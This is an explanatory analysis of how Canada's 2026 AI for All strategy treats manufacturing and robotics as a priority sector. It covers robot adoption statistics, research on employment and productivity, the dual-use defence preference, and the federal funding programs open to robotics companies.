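# Robotics as a priority sector in Canada's AI for All strategy

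## What is AI for All, and what does it say about robotics?

AI for All is Canada's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal innovation department, published it as *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 4 June 2026, and Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it the same day at Toronto General Hospital. The fifty-page document covers subjects from privacy law and job training to data centres and foreign partnerships. In it, the government names five priority sectors in which it intends to concentrate investment, including "Manufacturing and Robotics".

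Canada was the first country to launch a national AI strategy and updated it in 2022, as Global News reported. In September 2025, Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, promised a "refreshed" strategy before the end of the year, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa planning ‘refreshed’ AI strategy, data protection bill* (2025). The new strategy came out about five months late.

The government prepared for the strategy with what it called a 30-day national sprint. From 1 to 31 October 2025, the department ran an online consultation that drew more than 11,300 submissions. It was the largest in the department's history, according to its summary, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026). Solomon also appointed a task force of 28 people from business, universities and civil society, who delivered 32 reports.

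Robotics hardly figured in the consultation. The department organized its questions and the membership of its *AI Strategy Task Force* under eight themes, including research talent, commercialization, infrastructure and security, but not robotics. Of the 1,860 respondents who gave their sector, 77 worked in manufacturing and 645 in information technology, though these numbers are only a rough guide because most respondents gave no sector. The Canadian Robotics Council, a non-profit founded in 2023, had called in its 2024 report for a separate national robotics strategy built around adoption and training, as Kronfli describes in *Robotics skills-training can tackle productivity crisis*. The government instead included robotics in its AI strategy.

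### Pillars and targets

The government sorts its plans into six "pillars". Condensed from the strategy and from the department's *Overview of Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, they are:

1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy. The government will modernize privacy and online safety law and expand its capacity to evaluate AI systems.
2. Empowering Canadians. It will offer AI training to everyone and create AI-related jobs and work placements for young people.
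3. Powering shared prosperity. It will help small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) adopt AI, and will use more AI in public services.
4. Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation. It will support computing capacity under Canadian control and fund more researchers.
5. Scaling Canadian champions. It will help Canadian AI companies find growth capital and will buy from them itself.
6. Building trusted partnerships and global alliances. It will work with allied countries on standards, joint investment and access to markets.

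The main target is for 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%. The 12% figure comes from Statistics Canada, which asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The department puts the share among small and medium-sized businesses at about 8%, compared with 26% in Germany and 18% in France. It also hopes for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a 3% gain in gross domestic product, close to $200 billion.

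The 60% target is for the share of businesses that use AI. A factory that starts scheduling production with AI software raises that share as much as one that installs AI-guided robots, while a factory that buys robots without AI does not raise it. The strategy sets no target for the number of robots in use or the number of Canadian companies that make them.

### The passage on manufacturing and robotics

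The five priority sectors are health and life sciences, energy and natural resources, transportation, agriculture, and manufacturing and robotics. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explains the choice in general terms, describing these as sectors "where our scientific, economic and industrial strengths converge" and where investment can bring both commercial success and "sovereign resilience". It then gives each sector one sentence.

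AI for All cites persistent labour shortages and "growing reshoring pressures" as reasons for its focus on manufacturing and robotics. It aims to make Canada more competitive in advanced manufacturing and defence production, for which the government considers industrial AI and robotics "essential".

Reshoring means bringing production back from abroad. A company that moved work overseas to save on wages has less reason to keep it there once machines do much of the work. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's own trade body, argues on its page *Industrial Robots* that robots let companies in high-cost countries bring home parts of their supply chains. The government's phrase most naturally means that production is returning, or ought to return, to Canada and that there are too few workers to staff it, though "pressures" could also come from other countries pulling production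 out of Canada.

The sentence does not mention any Canadian strength in robotics, though Canada may well have some. The entries for three other sectors open with Canadian strengths: research institutions and a universal health system for health, energy output and mineral reserves for energy, and farm exports for agriculture. The entry for manufacturing and robotics is based only on need, as is most of the entry for transportation. This does not fit well with the stated test of converging strengths.

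### Robots, cobots, integrators and physical AI

The strategy does not define robotics. The usual definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy that moves about, handles things or positions them. Autonomy here means that the machine can do its task based on its own state and sensor readings, without a person stepping in. An arm that someone steers from a distance lacks this autonomy, so ISO calls it a "robotic device". The narrower term "industrial robot" refers to a reprogrammable, multipurpose arm that moves in three or more axes and works in an industrial setting.

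A cobot, short for collaborative robot, is a robot that shares a workspace with people. Cobots made up 10.5% of the industrial robots that companies installed worldwide in 2023, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *How robots work alongside humans*. The federation says most cobots need no extra safety measures on the factory floor, but standards writers have become warier of that idea. Manufacturing Dive reports that the latest revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, no longer labels machines as cobots and uses the term "collaborative application" instead. The change makes sense because safety depends on the whole job, including the tool. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper is dangerous with a blade.

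ISO regards an industrial robot by itself as partly completed machinery. It does nothing useful until someone fits a gripper or a welding gun, adds sensors, writes the task program and installs safeguards. A company that does this for a customer is called an integrator. ISO (2025) devotes the second part of the same standard, ISO 10218-2, to this work because the hazards vary by application.

Physical AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot or a self-driving truck. When it announced a position paper in February 2026, the International Federation of Robotics described the vision as giving AI "its own robot body". Physical AI overlaps with robotics, but some robots have no AI, such as a welding arm that repeats one taught path, and some physical AI, such as a self-driving truck, would not be counted as an industrial robot. The government writes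 of "industrial AI and robotics", so on a plain reading the priority sector also includes robots without AI, even though they do not help meet the 60% target.

### The instruction to favour dual-use applications

The government adds that investments in all five sectors "will also prioritize dual-use applications", meaning products with both civilian and military uses. Manufacturing and robotics is the only sector whose own entry mentions defence.

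The government cites Canada's security commitments and its Defence Industrial Strategy, a February 2026 plan to have Canadian companies supply more of what the armed forces buy, as its reason for making robotics a priority. *Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy* (2026) lists robotics, along with space, AI and drones, among the Canadian industrial strengths that matter increasingly for defence. It also lists an initial ten "key sovereign capabilities" that the government wants to have at home. These include "uncrewed and autonomous systems" on land, in the air and at sea, but not robotics as such. In these ten areas, the government intends as a rule to direct new defence contracts to Canadian firms, and to adjust procurement law if necessary.

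A robotics company can therefore meet the dual-use preference in two ways. It can sell machines that the military operates, such as an uncrewed ground vehicle that also inspects mines, or machines that make military goods, such as a welding cell that builds both tractor frames and armoured hulls. The first kind of company has the clearer claim, because its product is on the defence list. The second kind's claim depends on how officials interpret "dual-use". The strategy contains no test for this and gives no guidance on how to weigh a military use against other factors, such as a larger civilian market.

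The state may also be unable to carry out a plan of this kind. Transition Accelerator's *Building a Canadian Dual-Use Industrial Commons* (2026) argues that Canada lacks the manufacturing capacity and the industrial policy expertise inside government that its turn toward new partners in Europe and the Indo-Pacific requires.

### Robots elsewhere in the strategy

Outside the list of sectors, robots and physical AI come up in only a handful of places:

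- Sanctuary AI, a Vancouver company that develops humanoid robots, is one of three example firms under the heading "AI applications, embedded AI and physical AI". The department comments that Canada needs more firms and more adoption in this area.
- Maya HTT, a Quebec company, is the "early proof point" for AI that supports workers, with over 200 "industrial and physical AI deployments" and a claimed rise in production.
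- A profile of the Vector Institute, a national AI institute in Toronto, describes how Parvin Mousavi applies machine learning to ultrasound and robotic data, to detect cancer and stroke earlier and to guide surgeons during operations.
- Drones appear in a feature on farming, where they treat invasive species that an AI system has found in satellite images.
- Japan is a possible partner in robotics, along with semiconductors, industrial AI and quantum computing, through a joint economic committee.

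These are examples and prospects. The government lists its commitments in boxes headed "Key Actions", none of which mentions robots. The page on industrial AI, where Maya HTT appears, has no such box.

Some robots also belong to other sectors. The transportation entry includes "autonomous systems", which would cover self-driving trucks. Precision farming comes under agriculture, surgical robots under health, and automated drills under natural resources. ISO (2025) similarly classes robots by intended use, as industrial, service or medical, in a draft of its next vocabulary. A company that sells one mobile platform to warehouses, orchards and mines could reasonably claim to belong to three or four of the five sectors. That may help the company, since it can apply under whichever sector has funding. The overlap also makes it unclear from the text whether "Manufacturing and Robotics" covers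 all robotics or only factory robots.

### What the designation means in law

AI for All is a statement of policy, so companies have no legal duty to follow it and cannot sue for money under it. Legal duties come from statutes, regulations, court decisions and contracts. Federal funding requires Parliament's authority and, in most cases, a program with its own eligibility rules and a signed agreement with the recipient. The government can change the strategy without a vote, and it promises in the conclusion to "continue to review and update this plan". It did not use the strategy to revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a proposed federal AI law that died in Parliament in early 2025.

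The law firm Blakes writes in *Canada's AI for All Strategy* that the government "intends to concentrate" AI-related investment in the five sectors. That intention can still have effects, because the officials who design a program can write the sectors into its criteria. The AI Missions Program, a set of large projects that begins with health care, is an early sign of how this might go. The government promises later missions in "other priority sectors". Carney was more specific at the launch. According to the transcript, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he said the government would soon look to similar projects in energy, agriculture and transportation, leaving out only manufacturing and robotics.

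### Three lists of priorities

The government has not kept to one list, either. In the launch release, the Prime Minister of Canada lists more examples, with manufacturing and robotics as separate items and government services added. In the strategy itself, sixteen pages after listing the five sectors, the government promises Workforce Alliances in "six priority sectors". These alliances bring together employers, unions and training institutions to deal with skills shortages. They grew out of measures Ottawa announced in September 2025 to support workers hit by tariffs, as HRD reports in *Ottawa launches Advanced Manufacturing Workforce Alliance in response to tariffs*. That origin probably explains why the six fields listed on the Government of Canada's *Workforce Alliances* page match the strategy's five sectors so poorly.

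| List | Fields | Where robotics sits |
|---|---|---|
| AI for All, priority sectors | Health and life sciences; energy and natural resources; transportation; agriculture; manufacturing and robotics | Shares an entry with manufacturing |
| Prime Minister's launch release | Health; energy; transportation; agriculture; manufacturing; robotics; government services | Has its own entry |
| Workforce Alliances | Advanced manufacturing; care economy; energy and electricity; housing and construction; mining and minerals; transportation and supply chains | Part of advanced manufacturing |

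The strategy's priority sectors and workforce alliances don't fully overlap, which matters for some robotics companies. Farming is a priority sector but has no workforce alliance, so a company that makes fruit-picking robots is in a priority sector but may not be covered by an alliance. Construction has an alliance but is not itself a priority sector, so a company that makes bricklaying robots is in a priority sector only if "robotics" means every kind of robot.

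## How widely does Canada use robots, and what do they do to output and jobs?

The government chose manufacturing and robotics because it thinks Canada has too few workers and ought to make more at home. That reasoning is stronger if Canadian factories lag behind others in using robots, and if robots help factories produce more with the workers they can find. The evidence of a lag is mixed. Canadian companies that buy robots tend to do well, but they also tend to employ more people, which complicates the argument about labour shortages.

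### Robots in Canadian factories

Robot use is usually measured by robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Canada's density was 242 in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures published in November 2026 by the Spanish trade magazine Interempresas in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. That is well above the world average and about level with the European Union's 240, but a quarter below the United States. The installation figures below come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

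| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2025 | World rank by density | Robots installed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 1st | 30,000 |
| Germany | 469 | 3rd | Under 25,000 |
| United States | 323 | 8th | Almost 38,500 |
| Canada | 242 | Between 9th and 18th | Almost 4,000 |
| China | 193 | 19th | 354,000 |
| World | 152 | | Over 600,000 |

Canada's rank is a range because the magazine gives ranks only for the countries above and below it. Canada does worse in a different ranking. *Robotics Technologies Adoption*, a Statistics Canada analysis (Chatti, Di Marco and Li, 2024), cites the federation as placing Canada 15th for robot adoption in 2023, behind Mexico and Thailand. That list almost certainly counts robots installed rather than density, because Mexico came ninth with only 64 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. A country can place well on such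 a list just because it has many factories.

Canadian factories installed 5% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, while installations worldwide rose 11%. Over the five years to 2025, Canadian installations grew by an average of 9% a year.

### What density leaves out

The robot counts used to calculate the density figures come from the federation and national robot associations, and the Canadian employment figures come from Statistics Canada, according to Our World in Data's *Industrial robots in operation per 1000 employees* (2026).

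Robot density is the number of robots relative to the number of employees, so it can change when employment data are revised. Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016* (2024) ranked China third in the world, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees in 2023. A year later, the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put China's density at 166. Chinese factories had installed 295,000 more robots in the meantime, but the federation had switched to new employment data. South Korea's density also fell in 2025, from 1,220 to 1,066, probably because of a revision too, since its factories kept installing robots at the usual pace. Canada's density rose from 241 to 242, which means little in a series that moves this much.

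Density also leaves out most of the newer kinds of robot because it covers only industrial robots. The federation separately counts service robots, which International Federation of Robotics (2026) defines as robots that do useful tasks for people or equipment. Companies worldwide bought almost 250,000 service robots for professional use in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). Canada's density therefore excludes self-driving carts that carry parts around factories, as well as robots in warehouses, orchards and hospitals.

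Robot density also leaves out software, which is a serious gap for a strategy about AI. A camera system that lets an old arm pick loose parts out of a bin may be worth more to a factory than a second arm, but it doesn't raise density.

### The car industry's share

Carmakers and their suppliers bought 1,800 of the 3,800 industrial robots that Canadian companies installed in 2024, or 47%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025). The industry's share was 40% in the United States and 63% in Mexico. Its US share fell to about 36% in 2025, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

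Canada's total therefore depends heavily on a few large investment decisions. In 2024 the car industry installed 28% fewer robots in Canada than the year before, while total installations fell 12%. This implies that all other industries together installed about 10% more.

The federation says the industry cancelled many major projects because of uncertainty over trade policy. It expected Canadian installations to fall again in 2025, but they rose. The cancellations still complicate the government's argument about reshoring. Carmakers buy robots when they build or refit plants, so if tariffs push a plant to the United States, its robots go there too. Cheaper automation may make a Canadian plant more competitive, but the plant would still face the tariff.

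### Which businesses use robots

Chatti and colleagues found that 2.0% of businesses in the industries surveyed had adopted robots. The share among manufacturers was 8.4%. They used Statistics Canada's 2022 Survey of Advanced Technology, which covers businesses with at least ten employees.

Large businesses were much more likely to use robots than small ones. Of those with more than 250 employees, 9.1% used robots, compared with 1.6% of those with fewer than 100. Food manufacturers were as likely to use robots as makers of cars and other transportation equipment, at 11.4% each, so industry matters less than the car figures suggest. The car industry presumably has the largest share of robots because its plants are big and each needs many of them.

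Almost 95% of the businesses said that robots were not relevant to them. Many are surely right. An accounting firm has little use for a welding arm, and only 0.1% of professional and technical firms had robots. But some businesses may not know what robots can now do. The University of Toronto Robotics Institute's *New report and ecosystem data from the Canadian Robotics Council* presents the council's view that companies have few local success stories to learn from and so lack a basic understanding of how robots could help them. The survey doesn't separate businesses that have no use for robots from those that don't know how robots could help, and the case for federal help with adoption depends a good deal on how many are in the second group.

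Statistics Canada also asked the businesses with robots what had stood in their way. These are some of the 14 obstacles, with the share of robot users that called each one significant:

| Obstacle | Share of robot users |
|---|---|
| Difficulty recruiting qualified staff | 25.2% |
| Low return or long payback period | 21.4% |
| Lack of employee training | 20.2% |
| Difficulty getting financial support | 19.6% |
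| Difficulty fitting the technology into existing systems | 19.5% |
| Regulatory constraints or uncertainties | 7.7% |

Regulation ranked last of the 14 obstacles. This is useful evidence on whether unclear rules hold companies back, but the survey dates from 2022, before the current debate over AI rules, and the table leaves out any business that gave up before buying a robot. In Quebec, 14.9% of robot users called regulation a significant obstacle, compared with 3.0% in Ontario.

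A shortage of workers may be a reason to buy robots, as the government argues, but the problem buyers report most often is a shortage of people who can run them.

### Companies that make robots

Canada has nearly 300 robotics companies, most of them small and at an early stage, according to Chatti and colleagues. They supply little of what Canadian factories use. Statistics Canada reports that large global firms make most of the robot hardware in Canadian businesses, and make it abroad. The better-known Canadian companies mostly work on other kinds of machine, or on the software that runs them:

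- Clearpath Robotics, in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, makes mobile robots. Its OTTO Motors division developed self-driving vehicles that move materials around factories.
- Waabi, in Toronto, develops AI that drives trucks.
- Kinova, in Quebec, makes lightweight robotic arms, including arms that attach to wheelchairs.
- Avidbots, in Ontario, makes robots that clean floors in large buildings.
- Cellula Robotics, in British Columbia, makes uncrewed submarines. It is one of several Canadian firms that sell robots to the military, as Hemmadi (2025), in *Robotics firms want in on Canada’s defence spending spree*, reported.
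- Sanctuary AI, in Vancouver, develops humanoid robots.

Few of these products would raise Canada's robot density even if every unit stayed in the country. A policy to put more robots in Canadian factories would therefore mostly benefit foreign robot makers and the Canadian integrators who install their machines. Helping Canadian robot makers would require customers in warehousing, trucking, cleaning and defence. The phrase "Manufacturing and Robotics" covers both aims, although they call for different spending.

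Some successful Canadian robotics companies now have foreign owners. The American company Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, and the British online grocer Ocado bought Kindred Systems, which makes robots that pick items for warehouse orders.

Gariepy also chairs the Canadian Robotics Council, which formed a committee of investors in April 2026 to bring more money into the industry. He told the technology news site BetaKit that he wants "as much of the financial returns as possible" to stay in Canada (*Canadian Robotics Council creates committee to boost investment in domestic robots*). The firms on the committee had already put more than $150 million into Canadian robotics companies, including Clearpath, Kindred, Avidbots and Waabi.

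The federal government also invested $30 million directly in the robot maker Sanctuary AI in 2022, and four years later it used the company as an example in AI for All. This shows that the government still favours the company, but whether the investment paid off depends on how many robots Sanctuary AI has sold since and how much of the work and technology has stayed in Canada.

### Calls for a robotics strategy

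Researchers and companies had been asking for a national robotics strategy for years before AI for All. The University of Toronto's Robotics Institute proposed one in 2020, according to the institute's *Robotics experts gather in Toronto to chart the sector's future*. Kronfli reports that the Canadian Robotics Council's 2024 call for one came out of a symposium with more than 160 participants, including labour unions and investors.

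The Council's chief executive, Hallie Siegel, made the request more specific in EMSNow's *What is Canada’s level of robotics readiness?* in 2025. She gave Canada a C+ and asked the government to give its new AI ministry a clear mandate for physical AI, along with a share of existing AI funding. Robots need this support, she argued, because they cost more up front than software and require patient investors. She also objected that federal policy, under a 2019 framework, still treated robotics as an emerging technology when many products were ready to buy.

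The article reports that 42% of Canadian manufacturers use "some form of robotics or automation", compared with 84% of German ones. Statistics Canada's figure of 8.4% does not contradict this, because it covers only robots, whereas the article's much broader measure could include a conveyor with a sensor.

Two months before the strategy came out, Gariepy told BetaKit that an AI strategy without physical AI would bring "only incremental benefits". After the government made robotics part of a priority sector, he still argued in BetaKit's *Is Canada building enough robots?* (2026), published in July, that Canada had the researchers but not the policies. He called for more help for small businesses that want robots and for more direct government purchasing. According to the same article, most of Canada's AI spending so far has gone to computing infrastructure and software.

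The Council's 84 members include companies that sell robots and researchers who work on them, and both would gain from a national strategy. The Council's claim that robots would raise Canadian productivity may still be right, but it needs support from people with less at stake.

### What happens at companies that buy robots

The best Canadian evidence comes from a study by Jay Dixon of Statistics Canada and two business school researchers, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu. It first appeared as *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) and then in a journal as *The Robot Revolution* (Dixon, Hong and Wu, 2021).

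Most robots in Canada are imported, and customs records identify both the machine and the importer. Because no register of companies with robots existed, Statistics Canada used those records to build a dataset called Robots!, which includes 3,085 businesses that had imported robot hardware. More than half of them appeared to use the robots in their own production. The researchers could then link these businesses to tax and employment records and compare them with companies that had no robots from 2000 to 2015.

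Companies that invested in robots went on to employ more people in total. The gains were uneven, though:

- The number of managers fell, and each remaining manager supervised more people. Dixon suggests that robots make production more consistent, so there is less need to check on workers.
- Employment of middle-skilled workers, meaning those with a trade certificate or a college diploma, fell.
- Employment rose both for workers with a high school education or less and for workers with a university degree.

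Advisor.ca reported when the research came out that companies with robots had, on average, 15% more workers than companies in the same industry without them. Chatti and colleagues describe the result as workforce growth of nearly 20% at companies that adopted robots. The two figures need not match, because the first is a gap between two groups of companies and the second is growth within one group.

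The results are associations, and robots may not be what creates the jobs. A company with a full order book may buy robots and hire people for the same reason. The researchers controlled for company size, unionization, outsourcing and other characteristics, which rules out some other explanations, but a manager's expectation of growth is hard to control for.

Dixon raises a second difficulty. A company with robots may take customers from competitors without them, and those competitors may then lay people off. Employment could therefore rise at every company that buys robots and still fall across the industry. Dixon cites American research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which looked at whole industries and found that one robot replaced roughly six people. That result and the Canadian one could both be correct. The industry-wide number matters more to a government that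 cares about total employment, but the Canadian study does not provide one.

The data also end in 2015. Most robots in that period repeated fixed movements, and robots that learn tasks from examples may affect different jobs.

Even so, the study bears directly on the government's first reason for the designation, which is that robots can relieve labour shortages. Companies with robots had more workers, which suggests that robots don't relieve shortages simply by reducing the number of workers a company needs. Robots could still help with a shortage of machinists and technicians, since the number of middle-skilled workers like these fell. They look less promising for a company that can't find labourers or engineers. Dixon also found that companies did not buy robots mainly to cut labour costs. Investment in robots was associated with a greater emphasis on the quality of products and services.

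### Output and productivity

In a newer but simpler analysis from 2024, Chatti and colleagues found that businesses with robots made up 2.0% of all businesses but had 7.5% of the employees and 11.5% of the revenue. They interpret this as evidence of higher productivity. These shares imply that businesses with robots earned about 60% more revenue per employee than those without.

Much of that gap reflects business size, because large businesses are more likely to have robots and also tend to have higher revenue per employee. Among businesses of similar size, the gap shrinks to between 23% and 36%. Differences between industries probably explain some of the rest. A car assembly plant, for example, has high revenue per employee partly because the price of each car includes expensive parts the plant bought from suppliers, which has nothing to do with how productive its workers are. The survey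 can't establish that robots caused the higher revenue per employee.

A study by Guy Gellatly and Wulong Gu of Statistics Canada found little sign in Canada's official statistics that innovation and advanced technology had led to sustained gains in efficiency, as reported in Lowey (2024), *Canadian business innovation and advanced technology adoption failing to improve productivity*. The study covers advanced technology in general, not robots specifically. Only 2% of businesses use robots, so even a large effect at those businesses might hardly show up in a national average.

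The government says in AI for All that Maya HTT's 200-plus deployments raised production line throughput, the amount a line produces in a given time, by 17% on average. That would be a large gain for most factories.

However, an average across one supplier's projects is weak evidence that the technology caused the gain. Customers tend to start with the lines that have the most room for improvement, and some of those lines would have improved anyway. A convincing test would compare them with similar lines that didn't use the technology. The deployments also cover "industrial and physical AI", so the 17% doesn't measure the effect of robots alone. Higher throughput also doesn't necessarily mean higher productivity, because a line that makes 17% more with 17% more workers has the same output per worker.

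### Who gains from the robots

The government calls its approach to AI "pro-worker". Rieger (2026), in *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?*, summarizes the aim as having AI work alongside people rather than replace them. The Dixon study gives this approach some support, since total employment rose, but middle managers and machinists at the companies studied may not have benefited.

The Open Roboethics Institute, a Canadian group that studies the ethics of robots, is concerned with power as well as jobs. In their submission to the government's consultation, *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation*, Rismani, Moon and colleagues argue that AI-powered robots will "centralize power to those who develop and own fleets of robots". They add that most of these systems come from outside Canada, which makes this a question of both sovereignty and working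 conditions.

The submission offers little argument for this, but the mechanism is easy to imagine. A warehouse that rents all its robots from one supplier depends on that supplier for software updates and repairs and has to accept the prices it sets, while the supplier collects data from every site it serves. The warehouse's workers lose some bargaining power, because a strike matters less to a company whose machines keep running.

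Dixon's study offers some evidence that robots do not inevitably concentrate power at the top of a company. After companies invested in robots, some decisions moved up from managers to owners, and others moved down to production workers. The study did not examine power between companies and their robot suppliers, which is the subject of the institute's argument about foreign ownership.

The main union complaint in the submission is that employers tell workers about automation only after making the decisions. The submission draws this criticism from a 2018 report by Unifor, a large Canadian private-sector union, and from two rounds of consultation with unions, companies and researchers. Participants in the consultations also agreed that projects often fail or bring little benefit when employers leave workers out. Their view is based on experience, not on a measured comparison of projects with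 and without worker involvement. It is consistent with what Søren Elmer Kristensen, who heads a Danish robotics cluster, told EMSNow about Danish unions, which he said support robots because they see them as helping their members, not replacing them.

These concerns are compatible with support for robots. Siegel, one of the submission's four authors, wants the government to spend more on them. The four propose "automation stewards", workers trained to represent their colleagues from the time a company starts looking at robots. They also want governments to tie innovation grants to evidence of worker involvement, and to test profit-sharing and joint committees of workers and managers. Profit-sharing and the committees would do the most to reduce concentrated power. Stewards could advise companies against bad purchases, but only profit-sharing would give workers a claim on the money robots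 earn.

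## How much of the strategy's money can robotics companies get?

Before AI for All came out, the Canadian Robotics Council asked for a share of federal AI funding to be reserved for physical AI. The government did not reserve one. Robotics companies and their customers can apply to funds that total $2.33 billion, but so can companies in other industries, and businesses have to repay much of what they receive. The largest benefits come from tax measures that apply whether or not a company is in a priority sector.

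It is easy to conclude from the headline figures that robotics got billions. The accounting firm KPMG puts the strategy's commitments at "more than $2.3 billion" and lists manufacturing and robotics among the target sectors. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada attaches no dollar figure to manufacturing and robotics, or to energy, transportation or agriculture. Only health has money of its own:

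- $200 million for a first "AI mission" to improve health outcomes
- $100 million for a Health Sector Data Space, which will link standardized health datasets for research
- $100 million to extend VITAL, a platform that connects clinical data from hospitals, to five more provinces

If the five priority sectors divided the general funds equally, the manufacturing and robotics sector would get about $466 million, which robotics companies would share with factories that use AI but no robots. The strategy doesn't require an equal split, and health companies can apply to the general funds in addition to their own $400 million.

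KPMG's total is close to the $2.33 billion in the general funds, but the two figures probably cover different items. The strategy's new commitments total about $2.36 billion, including health, skills and safety research but excluding an existing loan program.

### Later AI missions

The AI Missions Program is the most likely way for robotics to get its own funding. Each mission is supposed to bring researchers, companies and governments together around a measurable target. The government has not given dates, funding amounts or an order for the missions after the health one. Carney left only one sector, manufacturing and robotics, off his list of likely next missions.

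The government also wants shared data platforms in other sectors after health, but gives no dates for them. It names energy, transportation, agriculture and natural resources among the fields with valuable data, but not manufacturing. Shared recordings from factory floors could help companies that train robots, since few small firms can gather enough of their own.

For now, a robotics company's best way to get mission money is to sell to hospitals. A maker of robots that carry linen and medicine could argue that its robots make hospitals more efficient, which is one of the mission's aims. But most of the government's examples, such as cutting paperwork for doctors and shortening emergency room waits, sound more like jobs for software.

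### The five general funds

| Fund | Amount | What a company gets | Who can use it | New money? | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | $500 million | Funding that businesses repay | SMEs that develop or adopt AI | Yes, on top of an earlier $200 million | In some regions |
| LIFT | $500 million | Loans and paid advice | Businesses with at least $1 million in revenue, or $5 million for robots | No, it began in April 2026 | Yes |
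| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | $500 million | Growth capital, sometimes in exchange for shares | The "most promising" Canadian AI companies | Yes | No opening date in the strategy |
| Compute Access Fund | $700 million | Affordable computing | SMEs | Yes, added to an existing fund | No opening date for the new money in the strategy |
| Commercialization at the AI institutes | $130 million | Expert help and programs for founders | Companies and founders who work with the institutes | Yes | No opening date in the strategy |

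None of the five is mainly a source of grants for businesses. Without LIFT, the new money comes to $1.83 billion.

### Regional funding

Seven federal regional development agencies, each supporting businesses in one part of the country, run the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The additional $500 million over five years averages about $14 million per agency per year. Opening dates vary by region, according to the program's page, *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, from ISED, the federal innovation department.

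Quebec's agency was accepting applications in November 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the agency covers up to half of the approved costs of small and medium-sized businesses, which must repay the money. It covers up to 90% for non-profits, which generally don't have to repay it but normally need an invitation to apply.

The priority designation has one of its few concrete effects at the Quebec agency. If money is limited, the agency may favour projects by businesses that want to adopt AI in the strategy's five sectors, which include manufacturing and robotics. Because the preference is for adopting AI, it helps a factory that installs AI-guided robots more than the company that makes them.

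A robot maker would apply under the program's other branch, for developing and selling AI products. Demonstration projects in that branch need a technology readiness level of at least 6 out of 9, which roughly means a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

AI also has to be central to the project, which rules out robots without AI, even though the priority sector seems to include them. The Quebec agency also lists retailers and transportation services as ineligible, and both are natural customers for a maker of warehouse robots.

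Elsewhere the terms are different:

- **Atlantic Canada.** The regional agency is taking expressions of interest and requires companies to request at least $1 million, according to ACOA's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative in Atlantic Canada*. Businesses repay this money as well.
- **Southern Ontario.** The agency took applications for the original program from 22 October to 20 December 2024, and FedDev Ontario's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative* lists that round as closed. This matters because Clearpath, Waabi and Avidbots are all in Ontario.
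- **The Prairies.** PrairiesCan's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) in the Prairie provinces* tells businesses to contact the agency directly.

The Atlantic minimum probably shuts out most first-time robot buyers. A small factory that wants one robot has no use for $1 million.

### LIFT loans

LIFT is the fund that deals most directly with robots. The Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a federally owned bank that lends to entrepreneurs, launched it on 24 April 2026 (McIntyre, 2026, *BDC launches $500M loan program to help small businesses adopt AI*). The strategy came out six weeks later, and in it the government promises only to "utilize" the program.

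Businesses can borrow between $350,000 and $5 million for robots and other automated equipment, according to BDC's *Productivity and digitally enabled equipment*. They have up to 12 years to repay and can postpone the first principal payments for up to two years. The loan can also cover installation and an integrator's work. The robot doesn't have to use AI, since BDC's list of suitable equipment includes "industrial robots with connectivity".

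To qualify for this part of LIFT, a business must have at least $5 million in revenue, have a plan for raising productivity and operate in one of seven industry groups. These include manufacturing, warehousing, construction, agriculture and mining, but not health care, so hospitals buying robots can't use it. A separate part for AI and digital tools requires only $1 million in revenue and covers all industries, subject to conditions, according to BDC's *LIFT*.

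Borrowers who work with a qualified Canadian supplier or integrator get a lower rate of 2.25%, according to BetaKit's *BDC’s new $500-million loan program will help smaller businesses adopt AI*. A factory could presumably buy a Japanese or German robot arm through a Canadian integrator and still get that rate. This suits the Canadian market, where most of the hardware comes from abroad, but does little for Canadian robot makers.

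Reports differ on whether projects must include Canadian content. McIntyre writes that a project needs at least one Canadian component, such as software or hardware. BetaKit reports that BDC can still support businesses that don't choose Canadian. BDC's pages list using Canadian suppliers as a condition of the lower rate, which fits BetaKit's account better.

BDC expects the $500 million to help more than 1,000 businesses, so loans should average about $500,000 or less. If every borrower took the maximum, the money would cover 100 loans. The government intends to merge BDC with Export Development Canada, which finances exporters, but BDC is operating as usual for now.

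### Growth capital, computing and the institutes

The Canadian Tech Growth Fund is for AI companies that have outgrown early investors and need money to expand. The government wants the option to take shares in some of them. This fund could do the most for an established robot maker that needs long-term investors.

To get money from the fund, a robot maker would first have to count as an AI company. The government doesn't say how it will decide this or how much it will invest in each company. Ottawa gave Sanctuary AI $30 million in 2022. If the fund invested that much in each company, it could back about 16 across all of Canadian AI. The government may also use its planned sovereign wealth fund, which KPMG identifies as the $25 billion Canada Strong Fund, to support "emerging national champions".

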